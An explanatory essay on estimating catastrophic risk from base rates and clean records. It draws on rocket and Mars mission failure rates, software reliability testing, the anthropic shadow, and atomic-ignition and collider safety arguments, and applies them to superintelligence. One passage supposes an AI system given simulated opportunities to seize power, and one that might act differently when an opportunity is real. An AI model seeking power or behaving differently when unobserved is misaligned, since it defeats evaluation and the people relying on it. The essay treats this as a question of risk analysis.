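The US Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches, so it needs to know how likely a new rocket is to break up and endanger people below. Its safety handbook lists first launches of new orbital rockets around the world from 1980 to 2008. Builders that had never reached orbit failed in 13 of 16 first launches, while builders that already had a successful rocket failed in 7 of 24. The newcomers' three successes were Europe's Ariane 1, Israel's Shavit and the American Pegasus. If experience made no difference, newcomers would do this badly or worse by chance less than twice in a thousand times.

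The FAA counts a flight as a failure if the rocket does not complete every phase between lift-off and orbit. Explosions on the pad before lift-off do not count, nor do satellites that stop working in orbit. Four more of the experienced builders' rockets kept flying despite a fault. The handbook advises analysts to treat such flights as failures unless a similar fault clearly could not endanger the public. Counting these four as failures raises the experienced builders' failure rate from 29% to 46%.

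More recent first flights have gone slightly better. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), by the launch-tracking company Slingshot, covers new rockets since 2010. It reports that 45% of first flights failed (18 of 40), compared with 27% of second flights (7 of 26) and 6% of third flights (1 of 18). Builders fix faults between flights, but some of the improvement may come from weaker projects dropping out. According to Kulu (2025), ABL raised over $500 million, lost its rocket on its first flight in 2023 and turned to missiles the next year. Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion and cancelled its Terran 1 rocket after one unsuccessful flight.

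With so few cases, an apparent trend can easily be due to chance. Seradata, the database that Slingshot uses, once reported that brand-new rockets had failed on half of their maiden flights since 1990 but on only 3 of 10 since 2000, and suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable. The later figure of 45% barely supports that idea.

Engineers have also tended to underestimate the risk, much as planners underestimate costs. The FAA handbook warns that estimates based on the reliability of a rocket's subsystems have often been too optimistic, partly because they miss human error and how systems affect one another. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, NASA analysts Cross and Vesely (2018) give the related reason that standard risk models describe a mature rocket, whose early faults engineers have already found and removed. They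 estimate that a hypothetical two-stage rocket has a 13% chance of failure on its first flight and a 1.3% chance after ten flights without a failure.

### One new rocket, several failure rates

Suppose a company that has never reached orbit is about to launch a new rocket. The table places this launch in three reference classes, each narrower than the last. The first row uses Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, which counts launches that did not reach orbit, and the other two use the FAA's figures.

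| Reference class | Period | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orbital launch attempts | 1957–2026 | 403 of 7,390 | 5% |
| First flights of new rockets | 1980–2008 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| First flights by builders that had never reached orbit | 1980–2008 | 13 of 16 | 81% |

The forecast rises about fifteenfold from the top row to the bottom, although nothing about the rocket has changed.

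The top row is the least useful for this company, because most launches repeat a design that has flown many times. Its failure rate also depends on how often companies fly their most reliable rockets. If one company doubled its flights of a dependable rocket, the worldwide failure rate would fall without any rocket becoming safer. Todd, Feast and colleagues wrote in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (2024) that the rate was still above 5% and had not improved significantly in fifty years. But Seradata's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) put it at 3% for 2024, and Jonathan's Space Pages lists 8 failures in 329 attempts for 2025.

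The bottom row is the closest match to the company but is based on very few flights. For a slightly smaller set of 14 flights, 11 of which failed, the FAA handbook gives a 90% confidence range of 58% to 92% for the chance of failure. The handbook describes this range as approximate because the calculation assumes that every rocket had the same chance of failing.

Writers in The Space Review, an online magazine, argued about these choices in 2006 after SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1. One counted the first orbital attempt by each family of rockets and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, so he rejected the common belief that most new rockets fail. Another article objected that the count mixed rockets built from scratch, like Falcon 1, with ones adapted from existing vehicles. A third called it unreasonable to judge modern rockets by the first years of spaceflight, when hardly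 anyone knew how to build one. The writers disagreed mainly about which flights to count, and much less about how those flights had gone.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as "new". Cross and Vesely looked at the first two flights of new American rockets by experienced builders between 1980 and 2017 and found 15 failures in 151 flights, or 10%. The FAA's figure for experienced builders was 29%. Cross and Vesely included second flights, required a builder to have had at least five successes, and counted a rocket as new if it had, for instance, a different upper stage, so their sample contains many variants of proven designs.

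The FAA has since proposed a way to decide when a narrower class is justified. Its draft guide for licence applicants, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, uses 67 outcomes from new operators' early flights, 19 of them failures. It groups them by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new.

| Group | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All new operators | 19 of 67 | 28% |
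| High risk | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Medium risk | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| Low risk | 5 of 26 | 19% |

The analyst then draws a curve of plausible failure rates for each group, using a beta distribution with parameters equal to failures plus 0.5 and successes plus 0.5. The high-risk curve barely overlaps the others, so the analyst can keep that group separate. The other two curves overlap heavily, and the "medium" group had a slightly lower failure rate than the "low" one, so the data do not justify separating them. The guide also requires a logical reason for any division, which rules out treating every fourth flight as a special class. The guide does not specify whether each outcome is a whole flight or one stage, so these rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

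The method depends on having past outcomes to compare, and for superintelligence there are none.

### Mars missions by decade and agency

The next table covers launches up to 2020 whose main destination was Mars or one of its moons. A mission counts as a full success only if its main spacecraft, including any major lander, did their work there. A launch that carried two countries' probes is counted once.

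| Decade of launch | United States | Soviet Union and Russia | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3 of 4 | 0 of 8 | None |
| 1970s | 3 of 4 | 0 of 7 | None |
| 1980s | None | 0 of 2 | None |
| 1990s | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2000s | 5 of 5 | None | 0 of 1 |
| 2010–2020 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 17 of 22 | 0 of 19 | 3 of 6 |

By this standard, 27 of the 47 missions failed, or 57%. But six of those 27 put a working orbiter around Mars and then lost a lander or broke down early. If those six count as successes, the failure rate drops to 45% and the number of Soviet and Russian successes rises from zero to four.

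Whether a Mars mission fails has depended more on the agency running it than on the planet itself. NASA lost three of its five Mars missions in the 1990s, including Mars Observer, and then none of the next nine. Every agency faced the same distance and thin atmosphere, so a single failure rate for all Mars missions leaves out most of what a forecaster would want to know.

First missions to Mars have had mixed results. The Soviet Union, the United States and Japan each lost their first probe. The European Space Agency's first orbiter worked, but its lander failed. India, the United Arab Emirates and China all succeeded with the first Mars mission they led, each launched in 2013 or later. These three countries could learn from decades of earlier missions by others, whereas the first developer of a superintelligence would have no predecessor to learn from.

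### Small satellites and their builders

Many universities build CubeSats, small satellites made from standard ten-centimetre units. Michael Swartwout of Saint Louis University keeps a database of them and grades each mission by the last stage it reached (Swartwout, 2016). In his grading, a satellite may be lost in a launch failure, arrive in orbit dead, make contact but fail early, begin useful work (partial success), or complete its primary mission (full success).

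*Only Half of the CubeSats Deployed into Space Work* (Schultz, 2016) summarises a talk in which Swartwout reported that about 25% of recent CubeSats had been dead on arrival, another 12% had failed early, and half had fully or partly succeeded. According to Schultz, Swartwout mostly blamed inexperienced organisations that built their first satellite with little or no testing in space-like conditions.

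Other estimates are similar, though their definitions of failure differ. *University CubeSat Project Management for Success* (Berthoud, Swartwout and colleagues) puts the failure rate of university missions at 40%. NASA (2019) found that 41.3% of all small satellites launched between 2000 and 2016 failed or partly failed, including the 24.2% that failed completely. Forecasters could therefore cite either 41% or 24% for the same satellites, depending on whether they count partial failures.

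Swartwout divides CubeSat builders into three groups. "Hobbyists" have no real experience, "crafters" have built small spacecraft before, and "industrialists" normally build large spacecraft under government contract. So many outcomes are unknown that it is hard to measure how much better the experienced groups do. In Swartwout (2021), which covers missions from 1999 to 2019 outside large constellations, the outcome is unknown for about a sixth of hobbyist missions, a third of crafter missions and two-fifths of industrialist missions. The industrialists' success rate could therefore vary by 40 percentage points, depending on how many of their unknown missions worked. The rocket data are much firmer evidence that inexperience matters.

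By June 2021, 194 of the 330 organisations that had built CubeSats had built only one, while 15 organisations had flown about 60% of the satellites. The average failure rate therefore mainly reflects those 15 organisations if each satellite counts equally, and first-time builders if each organisation counts equally.

### The N1 and the first Moon landing

The Soviet Union built the N1 rocket to take cosmonauts to the Moon. It flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and every flight failed before the first stage finished firing. On the second flight, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad.

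The first stage had 30 engines, and the Soviet programme never built a stand for firing them all together. The early engines could also be fired only once, so engineers tested a few from each batch and flew the others untested. They could learn how the whole stage behaved only by launching it. The fourth rocket came within seconds of the planned separation, but the government cancelled the programme before a fifth could fly.

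NASA did fire the complete first stage of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, on the ground. The Saturn V flew 13 times without a loss, although two engines shut down early on its second flight and a third failed to restart. This supports the case for testing a complete system, but we cannot isolate the effect of a test stand by comparing two rockets, especially since the Soviet programme also had less money and started later. Soviet engineers went without the stand to save time and money, whereas critics of superintelligence think no safe test could reproduce the decisive conditions.

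The first crewed Moon landing succeeded at its first attempt in July 1969, after NASA had rehearsed nearly every part of it:

- **Apollo 5** tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit without a crew.
- **Apollo 8** took astronauts around the Moon without a lander.
- **Apollo 9** tested the lander with a crew in Earth orbit.
- **Apollo 10** flew it to about 15 kilometres above the Moon's surface and turned back.

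By the time Apollo 11 launched, the main untried steps were the final descent, the time on the surface and the take-off from the Moon. Three astronauts had died during the preparations, in a fire during a ground test in 1967.

Neil Armstrong later said he had expected a 90% chance of returning safely from Apollo 11 but only a 50% chance of landing on the Moon. The two numbers differ because the crew could abandon the descent and fly back to orbit. NASA had planned the mission so that the crew could survive many of the failures that would prevent a landing, and it had another mission ready to try again. Critics of superintelligence doubt that AI developers could similarly approach the dangerous point and turn back.

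### From these rates to an irrecoverable project

Rocket builders can usually try again, so some take more risk. The FAA's draft guide states that companies following a "fail fast" approach generally have more early failures than those that try to remove weaknesses before launch, though it gives no figures. Isar Aerospace's first Spectrum rocket carried instruments instead of a customer's satellite. When it crashed after about half a minute, the chief executive called the flight "a great success". A team with only one attempt should be much more careful, which is a reason to think that a failure rate of 45% or 81% would overstate its chance of failing.

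Crewed spaceflight gives some idea of what greater care can achieve. By the end of 2024, ten types of spacecraft had carried people from Earth into orbit. Only the Soviet Soyuz killed its crew on its first crewed flight, a far better record than that of new rockets. But all except the Space Shuttle had already flown in space without a crew, so the first flights that risked lives were not entirely first attempts.

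Cross and Vesely also account for careful preparation. In their most favourable case, thorough checks before launch count as much as ten successful flights, which cuts the hypothetical rocket's risk from 13% to 1.3%. This is an assumption about an ideal programme, not a measured result, and they caution that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

Poor understanding could make the rates too low instead. Newcomers and experienced companies rely on the same well-established physics, yet newcomers failed almost three times as often. Building a working rocket evidently takes practical knowledge beyond the physics. If AI developers lack both practical knowledge and an adequate theory, they might do worse than any group in these tables. Yudkowsky makes this argument when he compares AI companies to alchemists, but no record shows how much worse they might do.

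These two corrections work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either for a project like superintelligence, so the rates set neither a minimum nor a maximum for its chance of failure. It is also unclear whether AI companies resemble new builders or experienced ones, since they have built many AI systems but never a superintelligence.

The choice between the failure rate for all launches and the rate for first-time builders alone has a large effect on the estimated risk. Suppose a forecaster used a launch failure rate as the chance of a serious fault, then assumed a 50% chance that nobody would correct the fault in time and a 50% chance that an uncorrected fault would kill everyone. The total risk would be about 1% using the rate for all launches and about 20% using the rate for first-time builders.

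## What a record without catastrophe can prove

Rocket analysts can count failures, but anyone who counts past human extinctions will always get zero. Optimists sometimes find that reassuring, because people have built dangerous things before and survived. A clean record is evidence of safety. Simple formulas can show how strong that evidence is, which depends on how many past cases could have caused human extinction and how closely the next case resembles them.

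### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose there have been n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of catastrophe. The chance that all of them went well is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be surprising. To find the highest p that is still believable, statisticians often look for the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
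2. Take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the risk per trial is therefore about 1%. A higher risk would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty, but any lower risk, including zero, fits the record reasonably well, so the bound is not an estimate of the risk.

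Someone who needs a single estimate can use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Before the trials, he treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Afterwards, he weights each value by the chance that it would have produced the clean record, and takes the average:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record gives the same result. The table applies both formulas to the optimist's claim, using the exact bound rather than 3/n, which is a poor approximation when n is very small.

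| Past projects that could have ended humanity | Upper bound on the risk of the next one (95% confidence) | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Only a handful of past projects belong in this count, so the fact that we are still here is compatible with a very high risk. Bringing the upper bound on that risk down to 1% would take about 300 projects without a catastrophe, even if all of them closely resembled the next one.

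### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nuclear weapons provide a longer record. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945. If each year counts as a trial, the upper bound is about 3/81, or 3.7% a year, and the exact calculation gives 3.6%. Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

| Assumed risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
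|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 1.2% | 38% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The 81 years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year. But they barely distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, since we would expect 81 years without nuclear war at either rate. Over the next century, the chance of nuclear war would be about 10% at the higher rate and about 1% at the lower.

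The 70% in the table assumes that the annual risk is exactly 1.2% every year. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure for the century because it treats the rate as uncertain, so the estimate falls with each year without nuclear war. After 50 more such years, it would be 1/133, or about 0.75%. The chance of surviving m more trials after surviving n is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next hundred years that is 82/182, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of nuclear war.

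These estimates also depend on what the analyst assumes before looking at the record. Laplace's rule starts by treating annual risks of 90% and 1% as equally plausible, which few people would accept for nuclear war. The beta distribution that the FAA uses for rockets gives more weight to risks near 0% and 100%. For the same 81 years without nuclear war, it gives an average risk of 0.5/82, or 0.6% a year, and about a 33% chance of war within a century.

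Both methods treat the years as interchangeable, but the number of weapons, the countries that hold them and the relations between those countries have all changed since 1945. Counting years without a catastrophe also leaves out near misses, which may reveal much about how close the world came to disaster in some of those years.

Nuclear wars that would end humanity are a subset of all nuclear wars, so a record without nuclear war sets the same upper bound on the probability of both. To get a lower figure for extinction, an analyst would have to know what fraction of nuclear wars would leave no survivors, which the record doesn't show.

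### Testing for extreme reliability

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft controls, which have far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, works through the calculation for software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. The table shows how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure.

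| Copies on test at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, a single copy would have to run without failure for about 3.4 million years to establish the target at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of these systems.

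Even if programmers fix faults as they find them, reaching a very low failure rate can take far too much testing. Butler and Finelli estimated how much, using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a curve to these figures and calculated that, if the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

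They found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently, when testers can run them much faster than normal. If a system received one input a day and testers could try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait would be only 1.3 years. Aircraft controls don't qualify because they process about ten inputs a second or more.

Redundancy is another possible solution. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 missions and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion missions. But if just 1% of each program's failures coincided with the other's, they would fail together once in ten million missions, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that experiments with separately written programs give reason to doubt it.

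Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if engineers start with no useful knowledge about a program and it runs for some period without failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running for the same period again without failure. Ten years without failure would therefore give about even odds of ten more. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same answer, since after n trials without failure the chance of n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1).

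IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software for its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Strigini and others have since developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a clean record with other grounds for confidence and assumes the worst about what remains unknown. Suppose engineers have studied a design and are 90% confident that it contains no dangerous fault. If the system then runs without failure for some period, the chance that it will do so for another period of the same length is at least 97%, however often a faulty version would fail. If the engineers had been only 50% confident, the chance would be at least 83%. Most of the improvement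 over Littlewood and Strigini's 50% comes from what the engineers knew before the test began.

AI developers can run many more tests than aircraft makers because software is easy to copy. Suppose a company gave an AI system ten million simulated opportunities to seize power and it never tried. The rule of three would put an upper bound of three in ten million on the chance of an attempt at each opportunity. But if the system then met ten million real opportunities, a risk that high would mean a 95% chance of at least one attempt. To show that an attempt was unlikely, the company would therefore need far more tests than the number of real opportunities it expected. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way when the opportunity is real.

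### When the next trial is different

Yudkowsky rejects that last assumption. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he argues that nobody can get a solid statistical guarantee for a space probe, because its tests on Earth and its journey through space are not samples from the same conditions. Similarly, he says that even after a person has had a thousand good conversations, no formula can guarantee that the next will go well, because no two conversations are alike.

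Byrnes's example of the bomb that might ignite the atmosphere shows how a formula can miss such a difference. If people tested bombs of rising yield, Laplace's rule would count each safe explosion as a success. After nine, it would put the risk of the tenth at 1/11, or 9%, without accounting for its higher yield.

How much the smaller tests help depends on the yield at which the danger might begin. Suppose the tests increase to the full yield in ten equal steps, and there is a 10% chance that some yield up to and including the full one would ignite the atmosphere.

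| Where the danger might begin | Risk of the full-size test after nine safe ones | Total risk over all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any of the ten steps | 1.1% | 10% |
| Only at the last step | 10% | 10% |

In the top row, the nine safe explosions rule out most of the places where the danger could have begun, but in the bottom row they rule out none. The tests cannot show which row is correct, so the experimenters would need a theory of how ignition works to find out.

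The total risk is 10% in both rows, because an ignition at any step would kill everyone. Working up gradually spreads the risk over several tests but doesn't reduce it. It would help only if the smaller explosions gave some warning, such as a measurement that approached a known danger level, and the experimenters were willing to stop. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb instead used calculations to address the question.

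The Chernobyl reactor shows how an operating record can omit the dangerous conditions. According to a commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had described in classified reports how such a reactor could explode in the circumstances that later arose. The authorities considered the technical remedy too expensive and instead wrote instructions for operators to avoid those circumstances. But the control room didn't display the value operators needed to follow the instructions, and a computer in another building had to calculate it. If this account is right, the years of normal operation didn't test the reactor under the dangerous conditions, and more such years would have provided little evidence about its safety under them.

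Another participant imagines a series of asteroids. People see the first one ten years in advance and deflect it with nuclear weapons. They have only six months to deal with the second, and the third is too large for all the world's nuclear weapons to deflect. Stopping the first two would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that people could stop the third, which requires an untried method.

The calculated risk from superintelligence depends almost entirely on which systems count as trials. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so if only superintelligences count, n is zero. Every level of risk then fits the record, and Laplace's rule gives 1/2, the average of the values he assumed at the start. If every existing AI system counts, n is large and the calculated risk is tiny. One participant mocks this way of counting by saying he might as well call GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019,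 humanity's first attempt at surviving AI. A sensible count would give partial weight to systems that resemble a superintelligence in the ways that matter, but no formula in this section determines how much.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

Even when the trials are alike, survivorship bias may also make a record without catastrophe misleading. Someone who judges investment funds by those still trading will overestimate their returns, because the worst funds have closed. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that a similar bias arises when people use their own past to estimate how often large asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions occur. People can only have a past that left observers alive, so they will systematically underestimate the frequency of events that tend to kill all observers.

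Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant impact during some period, and 90% of these impacts kill everyone on the planet.

- 500 planets escape an impact and keep their inhabitants.
- 50 planets suffer an impact, but some of their inhabitants survive.
- 450 planets have nobody left.

Only 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited have a crater from the period. If the survivors pooled their records, they would find impacts on 9% of their planets, although the true rate was 50%. If every impact were fatal, they would find no craters, whatever the true rate.

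Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could never discover such a catastrophe in our own past, but denies that this biases our estimates as survivorship bias does. The main reason to doubt this bias is that our survival is also evidence. Compare the planets above with another 1,000 on which the chance of an impact is only 10%. Of these, 900 escape an impact and 10 survive one, so 910 still have inhabitants.

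| What the inhabitants of a planet learn | Chance if the impact risk is 10% | Chance if it is 50% | How strongly it favours the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are still alive | 91% | 55% | 1.65 to 1 |
| There is no crater, given that they are alive | 98.9% | 90.9% | 1.09 to 1 |
| Both together | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 |

Someone who takes survival for granted uses only the middle row and finds that the missing crater is almost worthless as evidence. Someone who also counts survival as evidence multiplies the first two rows and gets 1.8 to 1. An ordinary calculation that ignores observers gives the same result, so the shadow disappears.

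The philosopher John Leslie argued that survival can count as evidence, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. In his example, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and hears them all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss.

There is an objection to this reply. If the universe contains a vast number of planets, some will have observers whether impacts are common or rare, so someone who learned only that observers exist somewhere would learn nothing about the risk. But a planet's inhabitants also know that their own planet survived, which is more likely if impacts are rare. Whether they may use that fact depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Ignoring it seems strange, so Thomas's side looks stronger, at least in simple cases like this one.

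### Bounds on natural extinction

Two groups of researchers have tried to limit the chance of natural extinction without being misled by the fact that we survived.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2005 paper that the date a planet formed is evidence of how often cosmic disasters destroy planets, even for observers who take their own existence for granted. If such disasters struck each habitable planet at random about once every hundred million years, a planet's chance of lasting another billion years would be about one in 22,000. If observers also take roughly the same time to evolve everywhere, nearly all of them would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, which would be very unlikely if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that they happen less than once in a billion years.

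In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the age of our species to set upper limits on the risk of natural extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. They concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%.

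This calculation counts our survival as evidence, so anyone who accepts the anthropic shadow could object to it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change the result much. They also found that their limits agreed with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how long related human species typically lasted. That comparison is useful because people can study fossils of species that died out as well as species that survived.

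Both papers concern dangers that existed before modern technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warned that their limits offer no similar assurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. Superintelligence would also be a new danger, so we can't judge its safety from the two hundred thousand years humans lived without it, just as we can't judge the risk of an accident like Chernobyl from the years before reactors existed.

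### What holds with or without the shadow

Both sides of the dispute can agree on much of this, including that natural extinction is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works for people who take their existence for granted, and the fossil record provides separate evidence.

The bound on nuclear war doesn't change much either, because such a war would probably leave survivors who could count it. If a nuclear war at any time since 1945 would have left only a 50% chance that anyone would be here now to study the record, treating survival as given would raise the upper bound only from 3.6% to 4.4% a year.

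The dispute matters most for events that would certainly kill everyone. If Thomas is right, a hundred trials without catastrophe still suggest that the risk is at most about 3% per trial. If Ćirković and colleagues are right that we may not count our own survival, those trials show nothing about the risk, because any survivor would see the same record. The ordinary formulas therefore give the most reassurance that past survivals alone can provide. A claim that the risk is much lower than about one in n after n trials needs other support, such as a theory of how the catastrophe would happen or a record of smaller accidents that people lived to investigate.

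## When calculation had to replace experience

Physicists relied on theory instead of a record of survival when they asked whether the first atomic bomb might burn up the atmosphere, and again when critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Both cases are precedents for judging such a danger in advance, and in neither did the feared catastrophe happen. Two other careful calculations, about a hydrogen bomb and about nuclear reactors, were less accurate.

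### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. They also discussed hydrogen in the oceans, according to Compton's later account, as retold by Nautilus.

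The two men thought further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not ignite, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of ignition was very low.

In 1946, a year after the Trinity test of the first bomb, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report. They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose:

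1. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy. The three assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any likely reaction could give.
2. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. They therefore assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and estimated the number of collisions from the size of the nuclei.
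3. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the burning dies out.

They defined the safety factor as the air's rate of energy loss divided by its rate of energy gain. This factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Even at that temperature, the air would lose energy about 60% faster than it gained it.

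No bomb could heat the air to anything near the temperature at which the safety factor was 1.6, a margin that would be alarmingly small on its own. Wiescher and Langanke put the actual temperature at a few million degrees. The hot region would also have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the energetic particles would escape before they could heat more nitrogen. According to the report, a bomb that could do this would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Electrons in such a large region would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which increased the safety margin further.

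Konopinski and his colleagues still recommended more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental basis. They could not rule out the remote possibility that the air would burn in some less simple way.

It is unclear how firmly physicists had ruled out ignition before Trinity. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they already knew it was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke write that the physicists could not call it impossible without data on fusion rates. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because judging it safe had required extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it sound safe by comparison.

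Physicists did not obtain the missing data until the early 1950s, when much larger bombs had made the question more pressing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and other nuclei fuse, and found that they do so less often than the 1946 report had assumed. The accelerator posed no danger to the atmosphere, and its results applied to bombs because the same physical laws govern nitrogen fusion in both.

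In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to set off a self-sustaining nuclear explosion in the oceans. They found that seawater would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and that even then the explosion would require a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons.

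### The disputed figure of three in a million

The often-quoted three-in-a-million chance of ignition comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who in 1959 reported a conversation with Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less. Some later retellings treat his limit as the Los Alamos scientists' estimate.

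The 1946 report contains no such probability, and its method could not have produced one. To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability of disaster, the physicists would have needed to know how likely they were to have underestimated the gains, or overestimated the losses, by enough to cancel that margin. Bethe denied that any real chance had remained. In the 1991 interview introduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said Konopinski had shown that ignition was "incredibly impossible", according to a transcript passage that undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums.

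Bethe's confidence and Buck's figure don't necessarily conflict. A physicist can believe that the laws of nature rule something out and still allow a small chance that he has misapplied them. But nobody has produced a calculation that puts that chance at three in a million, so the figure is poor evidence of how much risk the scientists accepted.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, people feared that the collisions might have one of three effects:

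- **Vacuum decay:** empty space might drop to a lower energy state, starting a bubble that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.
- **Strange matter:** a clump of an unfamiliar kind of matter might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until nothing else was left of the Earth.
- **Black holes:** a microscopic black hole might survive, settle inside the Earth and consume it.

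Physicists understand these possibilities much less well than they understood nitrogen, so they looked for an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. These collisions amount to a natural experiment with far more trials than people could ever run. If such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers would expect to see the damage.

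*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains an important difference between cosmic-ray collisions and those in a collider. A cosmic ray usually hits something almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may pass straight through a planet. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can create something slow enough to stay on Earth.

In an influential analysis for RHIC, physicists considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strange matter these collisions made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year of operation.

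Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

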